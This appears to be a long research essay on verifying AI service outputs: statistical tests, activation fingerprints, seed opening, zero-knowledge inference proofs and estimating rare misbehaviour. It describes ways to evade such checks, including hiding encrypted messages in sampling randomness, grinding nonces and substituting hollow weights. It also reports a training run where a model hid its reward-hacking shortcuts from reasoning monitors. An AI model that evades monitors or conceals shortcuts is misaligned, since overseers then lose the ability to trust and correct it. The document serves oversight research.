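If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical distortion, such as quantisation or a watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each. The test found that 11 of them gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

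Different distributions can also give a result of zero, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the trusted model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the service writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Two answers from the same source match at one position on average, and so do two answers from different sources, so the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The test compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can't detect differences in how tokens at different positions are related.

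The test's reliability also depends on the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, even at a reputable provider, so an honest service could fail the test.

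*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The overseer uses the trusted model to generate many answers to the same prompt, typically 100. It scores every answer, including the service's, by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be, then ranks the answers by score. The service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking if the models are the same, but its answers tend to bunch at one end if the service uses a degraded model. The prompts look like ordinary questions, so the service can't easily recognise the test and switch to the right model.

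This test was more sensitive than the one by Gao and colleagues in all the comparisons that Zhu and colleagues made, including those in which the service used the wrong model for only some of its answers. Mixing in answers from the right model still makes cheating harder to detect, because halving the share of answers from the wrong model halves the shift in the ranks, and an overseer then needs about four times as many prompts to notice it.

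### Messages that leave the distribution unchanged

No amount of sampling will expose an operator that chooses individual answers while keeping their distribution correct. For example, the operator could replace the random numbers that select tokens with an encrypted message. The output would still have the expected cross-entropy, matches and ranks, but an accomplice with the model and the decryption key could recover the message from the text.

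Demanding the seed would expose the trick, because almost certainly no short seed generates those encrypted bits. A joint coin flip would prevent the trick.

Tests of distributions are also poor at finding rare, targeted faults. If a service answers dishonestly only when asked about one company, an overseer who never asks about that company will see the correct distribution.

### What activation fingerprints show

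An operator can offer more evidence without revealing the seed. A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token it reads or writes. In a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, the operator uses a random formula shared with the overseer to condense the activations into a few numbers, and publishes this fingerprint with the text. The overseer runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999.

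Apart from rounding, the weights and the text determine the fingerprint. It is logical information in Taylor's terms, so the overseer can learn no more about the random bits from it than from the text itself. For the same reason, it can't show that the model chose the text at random. An operator could write any text by hand, run it through the right model and publish a correct fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues call the fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of "generation authenticity". In their tests on the largest model, fingerprints were hardly better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed when false alarms were limited to 1%.

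They argue that fingerprints still remove the main motive for using a cheaper model, because the operator has to run the right model anyway to compute them. But reading a text is three to five times as fast as writing it, so an operator could perhaps still save money by writing the text with the cheaper model and then having the right model read it to compute the fingerprints.

### Opening a few seeds

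An overseer can get most of the benefit of knowing the seeds while nearly all of them stay secret. The operator uses a separate seed for each run and commits to it before the question arrives. After the operator publishes its answers, a random draw selects a few runs. The operator reveals the seeds for those runs, and the overseer uses them to repeat the runs.

The chance of finding a bad run follows the same formula as grinding. If 5% of all runs deviate, 60 openings have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, chance of including at least one of them. This holds whether the operator completed ten thousand runs or ten billion. If a rarer fault affects a fraction p of runs, the overseer needs about 3/p openings for the same confidence. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its runs, and that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could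 do the checking.

These figures assume that the overseer recognises every bad run it checks. If it recognises only half of them, 60 openings succeed with probability 78%. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of honest runs, a completely honest operator has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Exact repetition avoids both problems, which is a good reason to use it despite the extra work.

The operator must commit before it can know or influence which runs will be checked. A random sample of 60 runs misses every bad one about 5% of the time, so an operator that could redraw in private would find a sample with no bad runs in about 22 attempts. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) prevents this by using a public network that emits a new random value every few seconds. The operator registers its commitments with independent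 servers, and the value emitted two rounds later selects the sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor instead poses as an ordinary user and demands a proof as soon as the answer arrives, when the service has already committed to its model and its logits.

An operator can commit to a seed it chose unfairly, so the overseer should also contribute to each seed through a joint coin flip. An operator that derives its seeds from a sampling key can open individual seeds but must never reveal the key. In imitation training, an opened seed reveals whether the actor wrote that answer, so the trainer must exclude those rounds from the critic's training.

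Opening a random sample of seeds can catch repeated cheating but will probably miss a single instance. If an operator hides a message in one answer out of a million, opening 60 seeds has a 0.006% chance of finding it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies the same idea to the parts of one run, points out that a stronger proof for each part doesn't help if the random draw misses the bad part.

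## What do cryptographic proofs of language-model answers cover?

An overseer who opens a few seeds still needs the model's weights to repeat the runs. With a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, the overseer needs neither the weights nor the seeds. Such proofs used to take far too much computation for large models. By late 2026, several systems could produce them, or closely related proofs, for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. These systems differ greatly in what they prove about the random bits behind an answer, and some don't cover those bits at all.

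### The price of a proof

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a forward pass of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. A forward pass is one run of the network over a text that produces probabilities for the next token.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that handles 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though its newer GPU probably accounts for some of the gain. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public GPU prices, proving a request of this size costs 6.4 cents.

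Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to a Chinese summary of the technical report, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), one GPU proves a single request in about 58 seconds and a batch of 24 in 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each. A user can check the 19-megabyte proof in 17 seconds without a GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours on a desktop machine to prove a pass of the same model over 1,000 tokens, and checking that proof took 17.7 hours.

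FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server needs to read the same text. The operator therefore answers first and makes the proof later on separate hardware, so a user may act on a tampered answer before the check fails.

An operator could also prove only some of its replies. In Song's tests, proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it, so proving a random 1% of replies would roughly double the operator's computing time. As with opened seeds, a random sample would probably miss a single bad reply.

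### Integer stand-ins for the model

Most cryptographic proofs of language-model answers cover an integer version of the model, not the floating-point model that companies normally serve. Proof systems work with whole numbers, usually as remainders after division by a prime. Language models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the additions. The designers therefore build an integer version that rounds in fixed places.

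The integers must not grow too large. If the proof used remainders after division by 23, for example, it could not distinguish 5 × 5 = 25 from 2, so a dishonest prover could continue the calculation with 2. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves that none of the quantities in its checks can get large enough for this trick to work.

Replacing the model with an integer version makes it somewhat less accurate. Solberg compared the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model with the original on text from Wikipedia. The two ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of that increase came from storing certain numbers in the attention layers in only 8 bits. The loss of ability seems smaller than these figures suggest. On two newer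 models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Solberg also reports that FlashProve's integer model had a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. *Seal, Then Sample*, which presents a system called Sampled Layerwise Proofs, reports that the top tokens matched at 84.8% to 84.9% of 334,705 positions. These figures come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In an early version of Sampled Layerwise Proofs, the integer model produced nonsense because it kept only 12 bits of precision in the running state passed between layers. Keeping about 24 bits fixed this.

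An operator that serves the original model but proves the integer one would often be unable to prove its own honest answers, even if the two models disagree only slightly. If they agree on 86.3% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, their first ten tokens will match only 23% of the time. Song points out that failed proofs also undermine secrecy, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model, and someone who sends enough questions can learn about those values from which proofs fail.

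The operator can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model, as Solberg intends. Song instead proves facts about the floating-point run itself. The operator commits to the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. For randomly selected operations, the proof recomputes the result from the committed inputs and checks that the committed output is within a rounding bound. Each check starts from the values the server actually used, so rounding errors don't build up from one operation to the next. In calibration tests on five models, honest runs stayed within the bounds in all 3.8 million cases.

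### Proofs without random bits

The simplest way to deal with random bits is to run the model at temperature zero (greedy decoding), where it uses none. Sampled Layerwise Proofs covers only this case.

FlashProve's default proof checks only the first token after the prompt, and shows that the committed model gave it the highest score. An operator could therefore prove the first token and write the rest of the answer by hand. An optional version checks every token of a reply and takes no measurable extra time, but Solberg reports that its test is looser than requiring each token to have the highest score. Presumably the test has to be looser because a service that samples its tokens often picks one that didn't have the highest score.

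According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling. It also can't detect a shortened reply, because the beginning of a reply passes as a complete one. A user might receive a valid proof for "This drug is safe for adults" when the model had gone on to write "but not during pregnancy". Song describes FlashProve's coverage somewhat more broadly, as "greedy or fixed-seed decoding". Neither Solberg nor Song describes a check that the operator drew secret random bits fairly.

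Greedy decoding may be good enough for an overseer who wants one reliable answer to a factual question, but it doesn't work for imitation training, where the actor has to vary its answers as much as a human would.

### A seed that everyone can see

Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choice of each token at temperatures above zero and the rule for when to stop. The proved statement is y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, F the integer model, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed. The seed comes from the client's nonce, a number that the client picks for this one request. Because the seed is part of the statement and the operator doesn't choose it, the operator can't get a different token by changing the random numbers.

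The seed is public, so the random bits aren't secret. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal some information about the run. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends that auditors use the current system for open-weight models. These auditors could re-run the model instead, but checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require the weights.

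Giving the client control of the seed prevents the operator from grinding, or trying many seeds to get a preferred output, but it can let the client do so instead. If the weights are open and the client can predict the seed each nonce will produce, it can try nonces on its own hardware until one makes the model write something offensive. It can then send that nonce to the service and publish the answer with a valid proof.

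### A sampling key that stays secret

Song's FlashProve-Next comes closest to verifying a computation while its random bits stay secret. It derives the random numbers from three values, and neither side controls all of them.

1. The operator publishes a commitment to its whole configuration: the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions to the model, and a secret sampling key K. It also gives a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed.
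2. The client sends its request with a fresh nonce of at least 128 bits.
3. The server draws a 256-bit nonce of its own and returns it at the start of the reply.
4. For each position in the reply, a keyed function combines K with the nonces and the position to produce random-looking numbers.
5. A fixed rule uses these numbers to pick the token.

The client sees both nonces but not the key K, so it can't compute the random numbers. The proof shows that the tokens follow from the committed key without revealing the key or the numbers. It also covers hidden reasoning tokens, which must follow from the key in the same way.

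The rule in step 5 is a compromise between two standard methods. Gumbel-max sampling needs separate noise for every token in the vocabulary, and proving that all this noise came from K would take a lot of computation. The other method compares a single random number with a running total of the tokens' probabilities. Song uses Gumbel-max to choose a group of tokens, called a bucket, and a running total to choose a token within it.

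Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens, split into three buckets of two. The first bucket contains cat (probability 0.40) and dog (0.20), the second contains fox (0.18) and owl (0.04), and the third contains hen (0.14) and emu (0.04). The server proceeds as follows.

1. It converts the model's scores into whole-number weights proportional to these probabilities, using a published table.
2. It drops unlikely tokens by a rule called top-p. With p set to 0.9, it keeps the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. These are cat, dog, fox and hen, with a total of 0.92.
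3. It adds up the remaining probabilities in each bucket.
4. It takes the logarithm of each sum, adds noise derived from K, and picks the bucket with the highest total.
5. It multiplies another random number derived from K by the winning bucket's sum, and picks the first token whose running total is higher than the result.

| Bucket | Tokens kept | Sum | Logarithm | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
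| 1 | cat, dog | 0.60 | −0.51 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | fox | 0.18 | −1.71 | −0.19 | −1.90 |
| 3 | hen | 0.14 | −1.97 | 0.37 | −1.60 |

Bucket 1 is selected. If the last random number is 0.72, the threshold is 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.432. The running total is 0.40 after "cat" and 0.60 after "dog", so "dog" is the first token to pass the threshold, and the model outputs it. Bucket 1 is selected with probability 0.60/0.92, and "dog" is then selected from it with probability 0.20/0.60. The product is 0.20/0.92, which is the share of "dog" in the total probability of the tokens the server kept.

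In practice, each bucket holds 32 tokens, so a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has 4,748 buckets. Each call to the keyed function provides noise for 16 buckets, so covering them all takes 297 calls, and choosing a token within the selected bucket takes one more. By Song's count, generating separate noise for every token would require roughly 56 times as much of this work in the proof.

The key is fixed before the client picks its nonce, so the scheme resembles a joint coin flip. Unlike activation fingerprints, it also constrains an operator that lets a cheaper model write the text, because each token must be the one the secret noise selects. If the cheaper model's draft passes this test at every token, it is the text the right model would have written. Song regards such drafting as legitimate, since services already use small models to draft text for large ones.

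### Choices that rounding leaves open

The server calculates its scores in floating-point arithmetic, and the proof recomputes them slightly differently. When two tokens are nearly tied, the two calculations may produce different winners. The proof therefore accepts a token if it could have won with some set of scores within the rounding bound. Song gave a computer-checked proof that an honest server's token always passes this test, as long as the server's arithmetic stays within the bounds it committed to.

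An operator who knows the key can exploit this tolerance by choosing the token it prefers from those that pass. Let δ be the relative error that the proof allows in a token's weight. A token with probability π, in a bucket with total probability β, then passes with a probability of at most about

(1 + 2δ)π + δβ.

Suppose π is 0.01 and β is 0.10. If the server computes its scores with 32-bit numbers, Song estimates that δ is about 0.0025 at a temperature of 1, and the token passes at most 1.03% of the time instead of 1%. With a common 16-bit format, δ can be as high as 0.24, and the token could pass 3.9% of the time. Song therefore requires 32-bit scores.

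The system doesn't put the whole vocabulary into one bucket, even though that would need the fewest random numbers, because β would then be 1 and the second term, δβ, would equal δ. Even a token with almost no chance of selection would pass with a probability of about δ.

### How many tokens may break the rule

FlashProve-Next checks only some tokens and guarantees only that the share of all tokens that break the sampling rule is below a public threshold. With the default threshold of one half, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without violating the guarantee. The same default applies to the rest of the computation, so the operator could also skip just under half of that.

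The threshold depends on the number of checks. The standard version checks 105 randomly chosen tokens. If half of all tokens break the rule, the probability that all 105 checks miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The operator can redo its commitments to get a new random selection, but even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of escaping detection would be less than one in a trillion. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes 691 checks, and Song estimates that proving would then take about 6.6 times as much work.

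The checks are likely to catch most operators who replace anything close to half of their tokens, but a few changes are much easier to hide. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 break the rule, 105 checks miss them all about a third of the time, so the operator needs around three attempts to get an answer past the checks. If only one token is changed, the checks miss it 90% of the time.

The operator may need to alter only one token to change an entire answer. If it changes the first word from "Yes" to "No", the model will usually go on to argue for "No", and the operator can generate every later token according to the rule.

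Sampled Layerwise Proofs also uses random selection, but it selects parts of the network's computation. It divides a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 parts and commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves the two parts that connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 1,259 seconds. If only one of those 161 parts is wrong, the proof detects it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%, and an overseer would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it.

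*Seal, Then Sample* reports a gap in its deterministic sampling, the method it uses to choose which parts to prove. The software derives the selection from the operator's own commitments, so a dishonest operator can keep changing its commitments until the selection misses the faulty parts. Each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The remedy is again an outside random value that arrives after the operator has registered its commitments, and the operator must not be able to register several versions of the same request. Song also offers a version with an outside random value, which needs 153 checks in total instead of 315.

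### Trying another nonce

Checking more tokens wouldn't stop an operator from redrawing the server's nonce. In FlashProve-Next, the server picks this nonce after it has the request, the client's nonce and the key. The operator can therefore compute which token a nonce would lead to, and draw another nonce if it wants a different token. Every token in the final reply still follows the rule, so the operator could pass even if the proof checked all of them.

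Steering the first token this way takes almost no extra computation, because the operator runs the model on the prompt once and then tries nonces against the same scores. If the model assigns "No" a probability of 0.1, the operator needs ten nonces on average to get "No". To steer a longer passage, the operator has to generate the passage again for each nonce. It might still try a hundred nonces for an important answer, which would usually be enough to get a result that has a probability of a few percent.

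Song explicitly excludes this kind of grinding from its system's protections. The listed threats are mainly ways to save money, such as answering with a smaller model, and an operator that redraws nonces saves nothing because it still runs the full computation. The exclusion makes sense for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but not for an overseer who suspects that the operator wants particular answers.

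The server's nonce protects the model's hidden scores. Without it, a client could keep the random numbers the same by reusing its own nonce across many requests, and gradually work out the scores. If the operator sealed its nonce before the client sent the request, it would keep this protection but lose its ability to grind. This would require an extra message, but it would make the procedure a proper joint coin flip, as long as the overseer counts interrupted requests as failures.

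### What Song tested

Song ran the complete proof at its intended strength only on a small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The run used an outside random value and 153 checks, and took 570 seconds in total for a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate. The proof was 8 megabytes, and checking it took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. With fewer checks, the verifier rejected all 14 attempts at cheating, which included changes to the weights, the hidden instructions and the visible reply. The sampling rule slowed text generation by 4% to 7%.

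Song proved a reply from a 4-billion-parameter model with only six checks, which is enough to show that the software runs but gives little security. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered separate matrix multiplications, disclosed the weights involved, and didn't connect the multiplications to the reply the user received.

Secrecy, the property that matters most for hidden random bits, isn't fully established. Song argues that an earlier version of the prover is zero-knowledge, but has not completed an argument for the faster version that produced the 570-second result. Computer-checked proofs cover many parts of the protocol, including the sampling rule, but they don't show that the program that builds the cryptographic proof enforces the intended mathematical conditions.

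FlashProve has a similar gap. Its designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the designers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

The table compares the five systems. The times are for different hardware and different amounts of checking.

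| System | What it proves about token choices | Are the weights and random bits secret? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Nothing; it proves a forward pass | Weights secret; no random bits | 13 billion parameters, 803 seconds |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | The answer is the greedy choice, if the unchecked parts are correct | No guarantee for weights; no random bits | 70 billion parameters, 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts |
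| FlashProve | By default, the first token has the highest score | Weights secret; sampling not checked | 400 billion parameters, 58 seconds for one request |
| Sable | Every token and the stopping point follow from a public seed | Neither | 32 billion parameters, 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve-Next | More than half of the tokens follow from a secret key and two nonces | Both, but the argument for the fastest version is incomplete | 0.6 billion parameters, 570 seconds |

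### Committed weights and advertised models

All of these proofs concern the weights in a commitment, so a user who wants to know which model answered also needs evidence about what those weights are. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". An operator could commit to a small model, advertise a large one, and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

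Publishing a model's architecture doesn't stop an operator from substituting a weaker model. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which an operator fills a network of the advertised size with zeros or other trivial weights. This network takes little work to run, but the proofs are still valid because the answers come from the committed weights.

For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and recompute Sable's commitment. If the weights are secret, the user has to rely on someone who has tested the model behind the commitment. An independent evaluator could ask for a proof with every answer during testing and publish the results with the commitment. Users who later receive proofs against the same commitment would know they were getting the model the evaluator tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants paid considerable attention to this use because it would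 show whether a company had modified its model since the evaluation.

The evaluator should test exactly the version that the operator commits to. If that is an integer version of a floating-point model, the original model's scores are only indirect evidence about it. Changing the hidden instructions can also change how a model behaves, even with the same weights. FlashProve-Next includes those instructions in its commitment, so an operator that changes them has to publish a new commitment. The evaluator then has to decide whether the old test results still apply.

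## How can an overseer learn more than that the program ran correctly?

A valid proof that certain committed weights produced an answer doesn't show whether the answer is original, honest or safe. The overseer still faces the informed oversight problem, in which a bad answer can be easier to produce than to recognise.

But in Christiano's view, the overseer only needs to understand what facts the model "knows", which is a narrower task than understanding everything it does. Linear regression, for example, can fit a line to data much more easily than a person could by hand, but it probably doesn't "know" anything that the person doesn't. In the case of the plagiarised novel, the important fact is which book the system copied. An overseer who knew this could judge the novel without following the matrix multiplications.

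### Running the program again

An overseer who has the program and the input can run the program again with fresh random bits. These are independent of the bits used to produce the published answer, so they reveal nothing about the original bits. The fresh bits don't need to be secret, so the overseer can read the full trace of every extra run.

If an overseer checks 3,000 runs and finds no bad case, the same calculation as for opened seeds gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of runs go wrong.

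Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million runs. A one-in-a-million fault would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that answers a billion questions a day, but 3,000 runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. And if all the runs use the same question, they can't reveal faults that only other questions trigger.

Fresh runs also can't show whether the published answer is bad. If a joint coin flip chose the original bits, the published run came from the same distribution as the fresh ones, so a low rate of bad fresh runs means the published run was unlikely to be bad. Reading the answer can change those odds. Suppose a model reviewing a loan application wrongly approves it in 0.1% of runs, approves it for good reasons in another 0.1%, and refuses it in the rest. An approval is then wrong half the time. The overseer can estimate this by keeping only the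 fresh runs that end in approval, about one in 500, but it still can't tell which kind of approval it received. If the answer is a long text, practically no fresh run will produce the same words, so the overseer can't estimate the odds this way.

In imitation training, traces of fresh runs avoid the problem that a trace of the original run creates. Suppose the critic sees one answer and the traces of 100 other runs of the actor on the same question. If the actor imitates the human perfectly, the traces don't help the critic, because the actor's answers and the human's have the same distribution. But if the actor often rewords a chapter from one particular novel, the critic can identify the novel from the traces and compare the answer with it. This works even if the actor's program is irreversible, since nobody has to forge random bits. It requires 100 extra runs per round, and it fails if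 the actor copies from a different book each time.

### Calculating instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wants to estimate how often a model misbehaves by analysing its weights. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each one holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

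The center wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. The main idea is never to assume that a network's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 random combinations, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the analysis implies that the other combinations behave the same way. If the network really does always output 1, the center expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator can answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

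The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, points out that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Good behaviour on the inputs people check may therefore be poor evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs.

### The matching sampling principle

The center conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c is a context and x is a string of random bits. The principle states that every network design has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, such that for any error tolerance ε,

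E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. Up to a constant factor, G can take no longer than running those samples, and π can be no longer than the weights. An earlier version of the principle had no context c, so the explanation could simply contain the answer. With a random c, there are normally far too many answers to list.

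To apply this notation to the overseer's problem, let c be the question, let x be the model's random bits, and let M(c, x) be 1 if the run goes wrong and 0 if it doesn't. Then E_x[M(c, x)] is the probability that the model misbehaves on that question. The estimate covers every possible string of random bits without using the one the model drew. Like fresh runs, it measures how often the model misbehaves on the question, not whether a particular answer is bad. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the estimate could be far off for a question that someone chose to defeat it.

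To support the principle, the center argues that a network can't depart from a simple prediction by more than chance allows unless something in its structure causes this. Consider a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Suppose only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so under the principle the estimator is only expected to match sampling in general. The center hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

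### Results on random networks

The best results so far are for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

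*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks. The input to a neuron in a later layer is a weighted sum of many earlier outputs, so it follows a bell curve only approximately. The method calculates the means and covariances of each layer's neurons, along with higher-order corrections called cumulants, from those of the layer before. Including more orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

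For networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and the fixed function to be a polynomial. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, where an overseer most needs an alternative to sampling.

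These networks are untrained, however, and their inputs follow a known bell curve. The center has also matched sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix, and it reports progress on trained networks with two layers. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the center's work, reports that methods that look inside the network beat naive sampling in earlier experiments on rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. In the personal overview, the Alignment Research Center researcher writes that the center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure to an estimator, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". The researcher adds that the center has done little concrete work on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

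A finished network might also be impossible to analyse. If someone scrambled a model with indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient observer could learn anything from its weights beyond how it responds to inputs. To address this, the center proposes watching the model's training and recording new structure as it appears, so that every fact the model learns is also added to the explanation. This would give the overseer the kind of knowledge Christiano has in mind.

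In one version of the principle, the program that writes the explanation receives the random bits used in training and runs for about as long as training does. The random bits of later runs can stay secret. But a commitment to the finished weights would no longer be enough, because the overseer, or someone it trusts, would need access to the training process.

### Paying for a report

Christiano suggested the report because the system itself may be the easiest source of information about its answer. Taylor and colleagues want the report to be as informative as possible, even when this lowers the story's score, but designing a reward that achieves this is difficult.

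Suppose the overseer scores stories out of 10. A copied story gets 9 if the overseer doesn't notice the copying and 2 if it does, and the system's best original story gets 6. The table shows the total reward with no bonus, with a bonus of 8 for disclosing a copied source, and with a bonus of 4 for any complete and truthful report.

| What the system does | No bonus | 8 for disclosing a source | 4 for any truthful report |
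|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and claims to be original | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies and names the source | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Writes an original story and reports this | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Without a bonus, copying in secret gives the system the highest total. A bonus for disclosure must exceed 7 to change this, but then the system does best by copying a book in order to report the copying. The last column gives the right incentives only if the overseer can tell true claims of originality from false ones. Otherwise, the secret copy also earns the bonus, and its total rises to 13.

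Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes a way around this. The overseer scores each answer before reading its explanation, using everything it learned from earlier explanations. It then adds a bonus only if the explanation tells it something new. If the bonus is 3, a system that copies a story and explains how it did so gets 9 + 3 = 12 the first time. If the system copies the same way again, the overseer recognises the method and gives the story 2 and the explanation nothing. An original story now scores higher. Each answer is a separate episode, so the system has no incentive to withhold an explanation to protect its future rewards.

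The scheme depends on explanations that apply to many cases. If the system names only the book it copied, it can copy another of 100 million books and collect the bonus again. An explanation of its rewording method would let the overseer recognise copies of other books too. Saunders acknowledges that it is hard to train a system to produce such explanations, because each type earns a high reward only once. A system may also be able to deceive the overseer some time before it can explain how, and nobody would detect the deception until then. Because the overseer rewards every new trick the first time, the scheme seems unsuitable for answers that could do serious harm on first use.

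### When training penalises disclosure

Many language models already produce something like a report when they reason in writing before they answer. This reasoning can reveal reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to earn reward without doing the task as intended. If an overseer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

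*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

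If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in related terms was therefore much larger than the drop in mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the mentions became shorter or used different words.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

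### Proving that a hidden run passed a check

An operator can keep a run's reasoning secret and still use the run's zero-knowledge proof to also show that its trace passed a fixed check, as with the plagiarism check in imitation training. The check's result is a single bit, so on average it reveals at most one bit of information about the run's random bits.

K could search the trace for passages from a library of books. It could also be a second language model that reads the hidden reasoning and scores it for signs of deception. The operator would then commit to both models and prove that the score was below some limit, and the proof would have to cover both models' computations. Nobody seems to have built such a proof for the hidden reasoning of a large model, although FlashProve-Next already ties hidden reasoning tokens to the committed model and sampling key.

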